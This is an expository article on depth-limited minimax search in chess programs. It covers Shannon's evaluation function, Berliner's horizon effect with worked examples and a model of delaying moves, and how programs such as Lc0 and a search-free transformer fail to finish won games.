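# Depth-limited search, the horizon effect and the objectives planners actually optimize

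## How a depth-limited planner chooses a move

Depth-limited search is the standard way for programs to choose moves in chess and many similar games. The program generates the possible sequences of the next few moves, gives a numerical score to the position at the end of each sequence, and picks the move that secures the best score against good replies. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) described this method some years before anyone had a complete chess program running. *Giraffe* (Lai, 2015), a thesis on a program that learned chess by playing itself, still called it the backbone of virtually all chess engines, with two refinements discussed below.

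A programmer can write down the exact goal of chess in a few lines, but most of the numbers that decide a chess program's moves are estimates of how good unfinished positions are.

### The game tree and its exact values

Take a position and draw a branch for every legal move, then a branch for every legal reply to each of those, and carry on until every line of play has ended. The result is the game tree. One move by one player is a ply, a word that Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, traces to Arthur Samuel's 1959 paper on machine learning. A search of four plies looks at two moves by each side. (Chess players usually count a move by White and the reply as one move, so "three moves deep" in Shannon's paper means six plies.)

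Each tip of the tree is a finished game, with its result determined by the rules. The programmer assigns each result a number: +1 if White has won, 0 for a draw, and −1 if White has lost. These payoffs are the coded utility, $u$.

Every other position gets its value from the positions below it. White picks the successor with the highest value and Black the one with the lowest, so for a position $s$ with successors $s'$:

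$$V^*(s) = \begin{cases} u(s) & \text{if the game has ended} \\ \max_{s'} V^*(s') & \text{if White is to move} \\ \min_{s'} V^*(s') & \text{if Black is to move} \end{cases}$$

This recursion is called minimax because it alternates between maxima and minima. Chess involves no chance or hidden information, so Shannon used von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of games to conclude that every position is a forced win for White, a forced win for Black, or a draw if both sides play correctly. A program that could compute $V^*$ would never turn a won position into a draw or a loss.

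In some games, a simple rule can replace deep search. In Nim, where players take matches from piles, you write the pile sizes in binary, one above another with their digits aligned. If every column has an even number of ones, the player to move will lose against correct play; otherwise that player can force a win. A program that uses this rule needs to look only one ply ahead, because the rule gives the exact value of each position it reaches.

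Nobody has such a rule for chess, so the alternative is to search the game tree, which is far too big to search completely. Shannon estimated that a typical position has about 30 legal moves, which gives about 1,000 possibilities for a move and its reply, and that a game has about 40 such pairs. That comes to $10^{120}$ lines of play. He wrote that a machine checking one line per microsecond would need over $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move. This is an underestimate, since $10^{120}$ microseconds are roughly $3 \times 10^{106}$ years. Even a machine a billion times faster would need roughly $3 \times 10^{97}$ years.

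Many lines of play lead to the same position, so there are far fewer positions than lines. Noughts and crosses, for example, has at most 362,880 orders of play but only 5,478 legal positions, according to Plaat's textbook *Learning to Play* (2020). Chess still has too many positions to examine them all, about $10^{47}$ by Plaat's estimate. Shannon considered a dictionary listing the right move for every position, but dismissed the idea because he estimated it would need $10^{43}$ entries.

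### Stopping early

Shannon's way out was to stop looking after a fixed number of moves. The positions where the search stops are its leaves, and the number of plies down to them is the search depth, or horizon. Most leaves are unfinished games with no coded utility to report, so the program needs another rule to score them. That rule is the evaluation function. Shannon offered this one as an illustration:

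$$f = 200\,\Delta K + 9\,\Delta Q + 5\,\Delta R + 3\,(\Delta B + \Delta N) + \Delta P - 0.5\,(\Delta D + \Delta S + \Delta I) + 0.1\,\Delta M + \dots$$

Each $\Delta$ is White's count of a feature minus Black's. The first five terms measure material (kings, queens, rooks, bishops and knights, and pawns). $D$, $S$ and $I$ count doubled, backward and isolated pawns, which are hard to defend, and $M$ is mobility, the number of legal moves. If White is a pawn up but has one more doubled pawn than Black and five fewer legal moves, the score is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, the same as for a symmetrical position. The true value of such a position could be a win, a draw or a loss.

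Shannon called the 0.5 and the 0.1 his own rough estimates. He thought that any principle of chess probably had particular counterexamples, although the principles hold statistically over many games. Later programmers added many more terms and spent years tuning the weights, and Lai replaced the handwritten formula with a neural network that learned its scores from self-play. In each of these programs, the formula or network estimates $V^*$ without searching further.

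Write $E(s)$ for the evaluation, again from White's side, and $d$ for the number of plies still to search. The depth-limited recursion is then

$$V_0(s) = E(s), \qquad V_d(s) = \begin{cases} \max_{s'} V_{d-1}(s') & \text{if White is to move} \\ \min_{s'} V_{d-1}(s') & \text{if Black is to move} \end{cases}$$

with $u(s)$ taking the place of either expression wherever the game has ended. With a search depth of $D$, White computes $V_{D-1}(s')$ for each position $s'$ that a legal move would produce and plays the move with the highest number. That number is the move's search value.

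The recursion puts $E$ and $u$ on one scale, so the designer has to set their relative sizes carefully. If a win is worth 1 and the evaluation is measured in pawns, the program will choose being two pawns ahead over delivering checkmate. The designer can keep the evaluation between −1 and 1, or can make a win worth more than any evaluation could reach. Shannon did the latter. He gave the king 200 points as an artificial stand-in for checkmate, so his formula treats winning the game as capturing a very valuable piece. He noted that any number larger than all the other terms together would have worked.

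Shannon called a program type A if it examines every line to the same depth, and he expected such a program to play slowly and badly. Three moves by each side produce about $10^9$ leaves, so even at a microsecond per evaluation the machine would take more than sixteen minutes over each move. He preferred type B programs, which follow only the promising lines and search forcing ones further. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's page *Claude Shannon*, type B programs led until the 1970s, when faster machines and better algorithms made type A programs stronger, and most programs today are closer to type A with some selectivity added.

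### A two-ply search with numbers

Plaat's textbook has a game tree small enough to work through by hand. White has three moves, here called A, B and C, and Black has three replies to each. The program searches two plies deep and evaluates the nine resulting positions.

| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Lowest score (search value) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 1, 2 | 1 |
| B | 3, 4, 2 | 2 |
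| C | 1, 6, 5 | 1 |

The program assumes that Black always picks the reply with the lowest score. Move A is therefore worth 1 to White, B is worth 2 and C is worth 1. White plays B, and the position has the value 2. The two leaves worth 6 do not affect the choice, because Black would avoid both.

Backing up the scores adds no chess knowledge. The 2 at the top of the tree is just the evaluation of the third leaf under B, which minimax selected. If the right score for that leaf is 0, then B is worse than A and C, and the program has picked the wrong move. A mistake elsewhere can be harmless. If either 6 were 600, White would still play B. Only the order of the scores matters, which is why Lai required only that an evaluation rise with the chance of winning.

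A program does not have to examine all nine leaves. Once it has calculated that B is worth 2 and that Black's first reply to C scores 1, it can skip the other two replies to C. This is called alpha-beta pruning, and it saves a great deal of computation in large trees without ever changing the value at the top.

After White plays B and Black answers, the program searches again from the new position instead of continuing with its old plan. This is called replanning. With a search depth of four plies, the first search covers plies 1 to 4 and the next covers plies 3 to 6, so the horizon moves forward with the game. The second search can reach a different conclusion because it includes positions the first did not reach.

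Mirrokni, Thain and Vetta (2012), in *On the Implications of Lookahead Search in Game Playing*, point out that a player who looks two plies ahead must model the opponent as looking only one ply ahead, because the player's search tree ends after the opponent's reply. An opponent who actually looks two plies ahead considers positions beyond that tree and may well choose a different reply from the predicted one. At limited depth, minimax plans against an opponent that uses the program's own evaluation and looks less far ahead than the program does, although it is often described as planning against a perfect opponent.

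Some leaves are bad places to stop searching. If White's queen captures Black's on the last ply of a line, White is nine points ahead at the leaf, even though Black recaptures on the next ply. Quiescence search handles such cases by continuing from the leaf, usually with captures only, until the position has settled, and the program then evaluates that position.

The search has to stop somewhere. Berliner (1974), in *Chess as Problem Solving*, observed that whatever the evaluation cannot detect at the leaf does not exist for the program. His thesis is best known for its analysis of the horizon effect, the bad choices caused by the interaction between the cutoff and the evaluation. For example, a program may give up material only to push a loss beyond its search depth.

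### Three meanings of "the objective"

Someone who asks what objective this program has could mean any of three things.

The coded utility assigns values to a win, draw or loss, the outcomes the programmer cares about. The program uses these values only at leaves where the game has ended, and in most middlegame positions a search of a few plies finds no such leaf. In those positions, swapping the values for winning and losing would not change the program's move.

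At each turn, the planner literally maximizes the search value. In a program that uses Shannon's formula, this is mostly a count of material a few plies ahead. Shannon noticed that this value can easily be changed while the goal of the game stays fixed. Putting high values on positional weaknesses makes the program a positional player, and examining forced lines more intensively makes it a player of combinations. Changing the search depth changes its strength, and none of these edits alters the coded utility.

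A search value applies to a single turn. After every reply, the program computes new search values from a different tree, and nothing in the code adds them up over a game. To describe what the whole sequence of moves serves, one needs the effective objective, which is an objective that a planner without limits would have to hold to behave as the limited planner does. For example, a program that looks one ply ahead and counts material always takes the most valuable piece it can capture, whatever happens next. A planner that could see to the end of the game would play the same way (ties aside) if it valued captures and were so impatient that no later gain or loss could outweigh a capture now. The one-ply program's code doesn't mention this extreme impatience, and its author may have written down only "win" and a table of piece values.

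Reading the effective objective off the evaluation function is tempting, and a result from outside chess shows why it doesn't quite work. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*, study planners that collect rewards along the way, and they separate the reward the designer cares about from the reward the agent plans with. They prove that adding a score $L$ at the leaves is equivalent to changing the reward at every step. If $R_O$ is the designer's reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in $s'$, the equivalent reward is

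$$R_L(s,a,s') = R_O(s,a,s') - L(s) + \gamma L(s')$$

where $\gamma$ is the factor by which the planner discounts each further step. Added up along a line of play, the $L$ terms cancel in pairs. Only the score of the leaf remains, minus a constant for the starting position that cannot affect the choice. In chess terms, with no discounting, scoring leaves by material amounts to paying the program for each piece at the moment of capture. If White wins a knight, makes a quiet move and then loses a rook, the payments are +3, 0 and −5, which add up to −2, the change in the material balance at the leaf.

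An objective of winning the game and collecting pieces does not fully explain the program's play. A planner that searched to the end of the game with the same rewards for pieces would play only for the result, because those rewards would cancel over the whole game, provided all finished positions had the same evaluation score. Sorg and colleagues cite the general theorem that a policy that is optimal under a reward altered in this way is also optimal under the original reward, although a limited planner may behave differently under the two. The evaluation and the cutoff together distort the limited planner's play, and replanning moves the cutoff at every turn.

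The search value equals the true value of the move if the search reaches the end of every line, as it can in noughts and crosses, or if the evaluation is exact, as it can be in Nim. Chess programs normally meet neither condition. For them, and for any planner with the same design, the question is when the coded utility, the search value and the effective objective differ, and in what direction.

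## How an unavoidable loss is pushed past the search depth

Hans Berliner, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and former world correspondence chess champion, judged that chess programs had made almost no progress against human players between 1968 and 1973. He took this as a sign that something was wrong with the design they shared. In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, Berliner (1973) called one of the faults the horizon effect.

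A loss beyond the search depth doesn't affect the program's choice of move, so the program can miss distant dangers. Berliner was mainly concerned with unavoidable losses that the search has already found. The program can often postpone such a loss by a ply or two. If that pushes the loss past the search depth, the search can prefer the delaying moves even when they lose material.

Other programmers had run into this before Berliner. He lists reports by Strachey in 1952, Greenblatt in 1967, himself in 1970 and Atkin and colleagues in 1971, and says that nobody had named the effect or properly catalogued its causes. He may have been slightly wrong about the name. According to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Horizon Effect*, Gary Boos, who worked on a program called Mr. Turk, told a panel in 1971 about an "Ostrich Effect" in programs that search to a fixed depth, which looks like the same thing.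 Gerald Tripard recalled in a 2010 letter that he had learned of "The Horizon Effect" while working on Charly, a program that played a match against Greenblatt's Mac Hack in 1968. A letter from four decades later is weak evidence for when the phrase appeared, but it suggests that the behaviour was familiar.

### Queen takes rook

Berliner starts with a position in which the two sides have equal material, but one side is about to capture the other's queen. A program that only counts pieces scores this position as level. One move earlier, White is a rook down and can capture a rook with the queen, but Black will then take the queen. A one-ply search compares the positions directly after each White move. Queen takes rook leads to the "level" position, and the other moves leave White a rook down, so the program takes the rook and loses its queen. On Shannon's values, White goes from five points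 behind to nine.

Quiescence search prevents this blunder because it finds that Black takes the queen. But Berliner pointed out that it also divides the search into two parts. The program considers every legal move down to the search depth, and usually only captures after that. If a threat depends on a quiet move, such as a pawn advance that traps a piece, the program can find it only in the first part.

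White can therefore improve the score of a line without improving anything on the board, by making moves that shift the threat from the first part of the search into the second. The search picks the line with the highest score, so it picks a line in which this has happened. Berliner called this the negative horizon effect, and described its products as diversions that "ineffectively delay an unavoidable consequence". (He used "positive" for a related fault in the way programs pursue gains.)

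### The trapped bishop

His main example is a middlegame position with White to move and a search depth of three plies. Friedel (2020) goes through it in modern notation in *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, a translation of a 1983 German magazine article. Each square has a column letter and a row number. B, R and N stand for bishop, rook and knight, and a pawn move gives only the destination square. An "x" marks a capture, and three dots come before a Black move written on its own.

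White's bishop is on a4, where a black pawn on b5 attacks it. The bishop can retreat to b3, but Black then advances another pawn from c5 to c4 and attacks it again, and this time it has no way out. A human player sees at a glance that the bishop is lost. The three-ply search compares lines like these:

- 1.Bb3 c4, then any White move. The regular search ends here with Black's pawn attacking the bishop. The quiescence search tries the captures and finds that White loses it. White can sell it for a pawn with 2.Bxc4, but Black recaptures.
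- 1.e5 bxa4 2.exf6. White ignores the threat and advances a pawn to attack a knight. Black takes the bishop, White takes the knight, and material is even.
- 1.e5 dxe5 2.Bb3. Black takes the pawn instead, and White retreats the bishop on the third ply. The quiescence search now looks for captures and finds none that win the bishop. The move that traps it, ...c4, isn't a capture, so the search never tries it.

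Black's better reply to 1.e5 is therefore to take the pawn, and the program gives 1.e5 a search value of about −1. The immediate retreat loses a bishop, or a bishop for a pawn, so the program plays 1.e5.

Black takes the pawn, and White's next search starts from the new position. The retreat to b3 is now the first ply again, so the search reaches ...c4 and the bishop is in as much danger as before. Berliner expected the program to try 2.Rxd7 next, capturing a bishop with a rook. After 2...Nxd7 3.Bb3, the search reaches its depth limit and the bishop appears safe again. On Shannon's values, White loses two points by giving up a rook for a bishop. Losing the trapped bishop would lose three points, or two if White gets a pawn for it, so whether a program plays 2.Rxd7 depends on its exact weights. Berliner had seen programs continue like this for five or six moves in a row, going from well ahead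 to hopelessly behind.

Friedel borrows an analogy from Julio Kaplan, a former junior world champion who wrote programs for chess computers. A driver whose car has broken down at night sets off with a small torch towards a lighted house and comes to a high barbed-wire fence. The torch shows what looks like a gap, with a mud puddle in front of it. The driver wades through the mud, finds that the gap is only a dent, and has to climb the fence anyway in filthy clothes.

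Extra depth would help here. A five-ply search includes the line 1.e5 dxe5 2.Bb3 c4, so the pawn sacrifice alone no longer hides the loss, and White would have to add the rook sacrifice. Together the two sacrifices lose three points, at least as much as the bishop is worth, so the program has no material reason to begin them unless a smaller sacrifice is available. The depth at which a program stops delaying seems to depend on how much material the delays lose, and a small model makes this exact.

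### A model of the delays

Suppose White is about to lose a piece worth 3 points. If White does nothing about it, Black captures the piece on ply 2. White has five delaying moves. Each one offers a pawn, worth 1 point, that Black has to take at once, which delays the capture of the piece by two plies. The evaluation counts only material, and the planner has no quiescence search, or has one that misses this threat, as in Berliner's example.

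After $k$ delays, Black captures the piece on ply $2 + 2k$. A search of depth $D$ does not see the capture if $2 + 2k > D$. The smallest number of delays that achieves this is

$$m = \left\lfloor \frac{D}{2} \right\rfloor ,$$

which is half the search depth, rounded down. White loses the last of these $m$ pawns on ply $2m$, which is still within the search depth, so the planner counts all of them. Hiding the loss therefore scores $-m$, and letting the piece go scores −3.

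| Search depth (plies) | Delays needed to hide the loss | Best score if White delays | Score if White lets the piece go | Delays actually played | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or 3 | 1 | −1 | −3 | 5 | 8 |
| 4 or 5 | 2 | −2 | −3 | 4 | 7 |
| 6 or 7 | 3 | −3 | −3 | 0 to 3, depending on ties | 3 to 6 |
| 8 or more | 4 or more | −4 | −3 | 0 | 3 |

At a depth of 4 plies, the first search finds that two delays would push the capture to ply 6, beyond the search depth, at a loss of 2. That is better than losing 3, so White plays the first delay and Black takes the pawn. White then searches again. The pawn is already gone in every line of the new search, so its loss doesn't affect the comparison, and the capture is again due on ply 2. Two more delays would hide it, again at a loss of 2. White makes the same choice four times in all. With only one delay left, White can't push the capture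 far enough, and the best remaining line is to give up the piece. The total loss is 7, which is 4 for the pawns and 3 for the piece.

Each search correctly finds a line that leaves White only two points worse off at the leaf. But White plays only the first move of each plan, and no search counts the material White has already given up. A planner that carried out the first plan in full and then let the piece go would lose five points, and one that searched deep enough to count the loss of the piece would never start that plan.

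At a depth of 6 or 7 plies, the two options have the same score at the first move. Depending on how it breaks ties, the planner may let the piece go at once, or it may play up to three delays and lose 6. From 8 plies on, hiding the loss requires giving up more than the piece is worth, so the planner accepts the loss of 3.

The same reasoning works for other numbers. If the loss is $L$, each delay costs $c$, and White has $n$ delays, then hiding the loss looks better than accepting it as long as

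$$mc < L \quad \text{and} \quad m \le n.$$

When both conditions hold at the start, the planner plays $n - m + 1$ delays and then loses $L$ anyway. If the queen is worth 9 and each delay gives up 1, the total given up to hide the loss equals the queen's value only when $m = 9$, at a depth of 18 plies. The planner clearly prefers to give up the queen only from a depth of 20. This assumes that White has enough delays. With only five, White can no longer hide the loss at a depth of 12, which would take six.

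More generally, if the loss is due on ply $t \le D$, pushing it past the search depth $D$ takes $\lfloor (D-t)/2 \rfloor + 1$ delays. Losses close to the search depth therefore need the fewest delays. When $t = D$, one delay is enough, however deep the search is.

### Delays in real positions

UC Irvine's *ICS 180, Winter 1999* (1999), a set of lecture notes on game programming, gives an example of this last case. White's pawns have trapped a black bishop, and White's rook needs three moves to reach it and a fourth to capture it, which puts the capture on ply 8. Black searches exactly 8 plies. Black's best move is probably to give up the bishop for a pawn, leaving three connected passed pawns (neighbouring pawns that no enemy pawn can stop) that might be enough to win or draw against the rook. The program is more likely to push a pawn with check. The white king has to respond, for instance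 by taking the pawn, which delays the capture of the bishop beyond the 8 plies searched. The program can keep throwing away pawns like this, and probably loses the game.

The evaluation counts each lost pawn as one point, but losing these pawns did more damage than that because they were Black's best chance of saving the game.

Another position shows several delays inside one search. Marsland based it on a study by Hermann Kaindl, and the Chessprogramming wiki reproduces it. White's bishop attacks Black's queen along a diagonal. Black can block the diagonal with four pawns, one after another, and the bishop takes each of them. That uses up eight plies, and an eight-ply search with a captures-only quiescence search may still score the queen as safe. The formula also gives four delays for this depth. Black loses 4 points by giving up the pawns, compared with 9 for losing the queen, or 6 if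 Black gets the bishop for it, so the sacrifice appears to be the better choice.

Friedel gives a similar position in which Black can win easily by giving up a rook. Many early programs instead sacrificed four pawns to block the attacking bishop, and only drew. In 2020 he wanted to let readers play against a program that made this kind of mistake, but the engine on his web page won the position for Black even with a thousandth of a second per move.

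An opponent who knows about the effect can also provoke it. Friedel tried this in 1983 on a commercial chess computer, the CC Sensory 9, set to a low level. His king could immediately capture the computer's knight in the corner, but capturing it would have let the computer advance its king and win with its pawns. So he moved his king one step away from the knight. The computer could still have won by advancing its king, but its search found that Friedel could then step back and capture the knight. It gave up a pawn to push this loss past its search depth, and later a second one, and Friedel drew the game.

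According to Friedel, the trick would have failed if his king had stayed next to the knight, because the computer would have found that the knight was lost in any case and gone on to win without it. This fits the formula, since stepping away moved the loss closer to the edge of the computer's search, so fewer delaying moves were needed to hide it.

### How far depth helps

Two decades after Berliner's paper, McCracken (1995) asked in a computer chess newsgroup post, *Horizon Effects in modern chess programs?*, whether the problem still mattered. He had found it hard to construct a meaningful position that would fool a search of 8 to 10 plies or more. He explained this with the same rule as the model. As the search gets deeper, delaying an attack eventually requires giving up more material than the attack wins, so the program finds the right move.

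He also described delays that give up no material. White might use a piece to chase a valuable black piece for a few moves. Black has to keep moving it to safety, which pushes Black's slow attack elsewhere past the search depth. If $c = 0$, the first condition in the model holds at every depth, and only running out of delays can stop the planner. In a worse version, White could have stopped the attack by moving a particular defender into place at once, but the search uses that defender for the chase, and the loss becomes unavoidable.

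McCracken admitted that he had trouble constructing specific examples. Brian Sheppard, whose company sold the Scrabble program Maven, replied that such errors do occur, especially against human players strong enough to steer the game towards them, but he did not provide a game that showed one either.

Programmers have also disagreed about how much depth achieves. Berliner, writing when the best programs searched about five plies, did not think that searching deeper could deal with the problem adequately. The Chessprogramming wiki quotes Amir Ban, who argued in 1998 that exposure to horizon effects usually limits a program's strength more than its depth does, and that searching deeper everywhere is a poor way to reduce the damage. Hyatt (2006), in *Re*, a reply on a computer chess forum, was less concerned. He recalled that the effect was very common at the four or five plies of the 1970s,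 but thought it had become much less obvious as programs searched deeper, partly because they had also become better at extending the search in forcing lines. All three views are compatible with the model, in which a deeper search means that a program needs more delaying moves to hide a loss. The extra depth helps a great deal if each delay gives up a pawn, but not at all if the program has plenty of delaying moves that give up nothing.

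### Hiding a loss and failing to see it

Every depth-limited program misses what lies beyond its search depth. Hyatt, who co-wrote Cray Blitz, the 1983 world computer chess champion, insisted that the horizon effect is more than this. He said the search actively "uses" its limit to keep unpleasant things out of view.

If the model's search depth is cut to one ply, the search reaches neither the capture on ply 2 nor the points lost by delaying, so the planner has no reason to prefer a delaying move to any other. If it makes an ordinary move, it loses only the piece, worth 3 points. The two-ply planner finds the threat and loses 8 points. It loses the extra five on delaying moves, which it chose because they pushed the capture past its search depth.

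According to Hyatt, the most common moves of this kind are checks and captures. A player in check must answer the check before capturing a trapped queen, so a series of checks can use up the whole search. A capture that threatens something valuable has a similar effect, because the opponent must spend a ply recapturing. Hyatt remembered an old tournament game in which a program had won a piece but was going to have to give it back. Giving up a pawn appeared to save the piece, for a net gain of 3 − 1 = 2 instead of 0. The program repeated this calculation and kept giving up pawns until it had none left, then lost the piece as well, turning an even trade into a loss.

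The horizon effect also differs from ordinary short sight, where the danger lies beyond the search depth in every line, because the search can contain information about the danger in another branch. In the trapped-bishop position, the line 1.Bb3 c4 shows how Black wins the bishop. The line 1.e5 dxe5 2.Bb3 ends with the bishop on the same square and Black ready to make the same pawn move. A human player would apply what the first line shows to the second. McCracken counted his chase examples as horizon effects because the search has enough information, in principle, to suspect that the attack will succeed. But minimax passes only a number up from each branch, so it can't use the reason for a bad score in one branch when it evaluates another.

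Saying that "the program hides the loss" need not imply any motive to deceive. Tripard, in his letter, compared the horizon effect to politicians who win workers' support by promising generous retirement benefits that come due after their own careers are over. Such a politician may know that the bill is coming, but the chess program just chooses the line with the highest score. Some lines score well because they stop before the capture, and the program treats their scores like any others. It also has no one to deceive, since it uses the score only to choose its own move and the opponent can see the threatened bishop. After the opponent replies, the program searches again, finds the bishop in danger, and makes the same comparison with one pawn fewer.

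## Gains taken too early and wins never finished

In the trapped-bishop position, the program sacrificed material to postpone a loss, but a search cutoff can also make a program mishandle a gain. The program may take the gain too early, or time its moves so that the search ends just when it seems to have achieved something. Berliner called this the positive horizon effect and thought other researchers had largely overlooked it.

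### A knight, an open file and a passed pawn

In one of Berliner's positions, White searches five plies and has a knight that would stand very well on e5. If the knight goes there at once, the search finds that Black can drive it back by pushing a pawn to d6. But White can first exchange a pair of pawns and a pair of rooks, which takes four plies, and then play the knight to e5 on the fifth. The search stops there, and quiescence search finds no captures that matter, so the evaluation credits White with a strong central knight. White therefore starts the exchanges. On the next turn the search reaches two plies further and includes the pawn push, but White can't undo the first exchange.

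In another position, White can clear the pawns from the h-file, the column at the edge of the board, at any time with a capture. A rook that controls an open file is strong, but human players have a rule against opening a file before they are ready to use it, so White should put a rook on h1 first. A program that searches three plies captures at once, because its line of pawn takes pawn, pawn takes pawn, rook to h1 ends with White in control of the file. Black then plays a rook to h8, and most of the advantage disappears. If White begins with the rook move, Black's rook move falls within the search and the file looks contested at the leaf. The program therefore rejects the better move because of a defence that Black also has against the capture.

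In a third position, White has a pawn two squares from promotion. Pushing it immediately forces Black to give up a knight for it, which gains White two points on Shannon's values, and a three-ply search finds this line. White could instead move a bishop to e5 and then to d4. Black can't prevent this, and afterwards the pawn becomes a queen and Black can't trade the knight for it. Replacing the pawn with a queen gains eight points, but the plan takes at least seven plies. The three-ply program therefore pushes the pawn immediately and may later have to checkmate with only a bishop and a knight, which is difficult.

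Berliner distinguished unreal gains from real but badly timed ones. White never gets a lasting post for the knight on e5, and the program credits White with one only because the exchanges use up the search depth. The open file and the promotion are real, but White could have had both in a better form. Berliner wrote that such timing errors usually can't be blamed on the tree search. He thought the program lacked the knowledge that a gain it has found may be worth more later, and a way to check whether it is. In the pawn position, it might be enough to know that White can attack the black knight. He suggested treating the pawn like money in the bank, which a program shouldn't spend before examining the different ways to spend it.

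(His definitions are less tidy than his examples. His definition of the negative effect also includes making an unachievable result appear achievable, which is what happens with the knight.)

Whether a program needs more knowledge to handle this position depends on how deep it searches. A program that searched seven or more plies might find the promotion and wait for it without any added knowledge about pawns. But a seven-ply search would have the same trouble with a gain that took nine plies. Berliner's point seems right for any fixed depth, because the evaluation counts a gain that White has already taken and may give no credit for one that White can take at any time.

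### When every win scores the same

Berliner also described a program that makes no progress. White is a pawn up in a simple endgame, and the evaluation rewards a central king. The program moves its king to the best square and then, because it has to move again, steps back as little as possible. The winning plan is to leave the centre, walk the king around the side of the board and attack Black's pawns.

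That evaluation prefers some positions to others, but a more accurate one can remove this preference. The coded utility of chess gives 1 for a win, however long the win takes. If the evaluation correctly gives 1 to every won position, then every move that keeps the win has the same search value, including immediate checkmate. The scores don't favour progress, so the program needs some way to break ties.

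In chess, delaying a win can turn it into a draw, because a player can claim a draw once each side has made fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Suppose White can force checkmate in ten moves, all of which must be accurate, and has no useful captures or pawn moves along the way. The planner looks four moves ahead (eight plies), and its evaluation gives 1 to positions like this one regardless of how many moves have gone by.

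| Moves already wasted | True value | Planner's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 40 | Win | Win |
| 41 to 45 | Draw | Win |
| 46 or more | Draw | Draw |

After 40 wasted moves, White can still give checkmate on move 50, but after 41 the win is gone. The planner's search reaches the draw only after 46 wasted moves, when four moves remain and checkmate needs ten. By then the planner has turned a won game into a draw, unless its tie-breaking happened to pick the right moves earlier. Its score was wrong for the five moves before it found the draw.

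In general, suppose the rule allows $N$ moves, the win needs $w$, and the planner searches $h$ moves ahead. White has to start winning after at most $N - w$ wasted moves, but the planner only finds the draw after $N - h$. If $h < w$, that is $w - h$ moves too late. If $h \ge w$, the planner can waste moves until the draw is within its search depth and still win in time.

A planner without limits may also waste the first 40 moves, because they don't lower its score. Any further delay would then lead to a draw, which scores 0, so it plays the ten accurate moves. If it has spare pawn moves or captures that keep the win, it can restart the count and delay again, but those moves eventually run out. It always moves to a won position, and the game has to end, so it wins.

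The fifty-move rule makes an unlimited planner with this utility finish the game, although the same rule turns the short-sighted planner's win into a draw. Without that rule and the rule about repeated positions, even the unlimited planner could shuffle its pieces forever, because every position it reached would still be a win.

### Programs that did not finish

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran into the problem with a chess program that doesn't search (*Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, 2024). They trained neural networks to predict how Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, would score each legal move. Their program plays the move with the highest predicted chance of winning, which amounts to a one-ply search with a very good evaluation. The largest network played at grandmaster level against humans in fast online games.

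When Stockfish finds a forced checkmate, it reports the number of moves to mate. The researchers needed chances of winning as percentages, so they converted every such report to 100%, which erased the difference between a quick win and a slow one. They also sorted the percentages into 128 equal bins. By their conversion formula, the top bin starts at a lead of about 13 pawns, so a position with an overwhelming lead and no known checkmate shares a bin with mate in one.

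In one game, the smallest network trained by Ruoss and colleagues could have forced checkmate in three moves with a knight check, but it chose a different knight check that led to mate in five. This would have been fine if it had followed through, but the network has no record of its earlier moves and may switch to another winning plan on the next turn, then to a third. The researchers report that the program sometimes failed to take a virtually certain win, and could draw or even lose because small chances of a mistake add up over a longer game. If the program threw away the win in one position in 200, for example, fifty unnecessary moves would turn about 22% of its wins into draws or losses.

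The effect may also show in its ratings. The largest network had a rating of 2895 against humans and 2299 against other programs. One of the three explanations that Ruoss and colleagues offer is that humans tend to resign hopeless positions, while programs play on and make the network finish the job. (The other two are that the two groups of players have ratings that are hard to compare, and that programs punish tactical mistakes more severely.)

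Strong play without search is no longer unusual. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies BT4, a network from the open-source project Leela Chess Zero (Lc0). BT4 reaches grandmaster level using only its move-ranking output, and it won all five games against a human rated above 2100. Five games are too few to show how often it would fail to win from a winning position, especially if the human resigned.

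Programs that search can also be slow to finish a won game. Oliver Brausch, who wrote the chess program OliThink, posted an example from May 2020 in the forum thread *Leela (lack of) endgame technique?* (2018). Lc0 had outplayed Stockfish 11, and Brausch considered the game won from move 40, but Lc0 didn't give checkmate until move 192. Along the way it promoted a pawn to a rook instead of a queen, then left a knight where Black's king could take it. Brausch had the impression that Lc0 sacrificed pieces for nothing in winning endgames and played properly only when a draw under the fifty-move rule was near.

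The last part of the game supports Brausch's description. Black took the knight on move 143, leaving White with a king and rook against a bare king. Stockfish reported that White could force mate in 19 moves, but Lc0 took 49. Its scores fell from about 70 to about 7 as the fifty-move draw came closer, which suggests that its evaluation took the limit into account. At move 186 the score jumped to 128, and Lc0 finished the game six moves later. This looks like the case $h \ge w$, where the planner starts late but can still search to the end. The earlier part of the game fits the description less well, since captures and pawn moves kept restarting the count long before it reached fifty.

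### Giving the program a reason to finish

A common remedy in chess programs is to score checkmate by its distance. If a checkmate is worth 1,000 and the program subtracts one for each ply it takes, mate in three (five plies) scores 995 and mate in five (nine plies) scores 991. The losing side gets the same scores with a minus sign, so it prefers to lose slowly. The coded utility assigns the same value to both checkmates, so this scoring adds a preference for the faster one. The added preference is harmless if any checkmate still outscores any unfinished position, because it only decides between wins that the search has already proved. It doesn't help in the ten-move example, because the planner has no checkmate within its four moves.

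Ruoss and colleagues borrowed this preference from Stockfish. If their network gives each of its five best moves more than a 99% chance of winning, and Stockfish confirms this, the program plays whichever of the five Stockfish ranks highest. Repeated positions needed a separate fix. The network receives the fifty-move count but no list of earlier positions, so it can't detect that a move would repeat a position for the third time and allow a draw. The program checks for such moves and sets their chance of winning to 50%, but it still can't plan ahead to avoid being forced into a repetition.

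Lc0's developers wanted the program to prefer shorter wins even before its search found a checkmate. *Lc0 v0.25 has been released* (Leela Chess Zero, 2020) announced an extra network output that predicts how many moves remain. The developers hoped the search could use this prediction to win in fewer moves and do less "shuffling". AlphaZero, the DeepMind program on which Lc0 is modelled, had no such output (Haque, 2021). The announcement appeared six days before Brausch's game, but Brausch was still using version 0.24.1.

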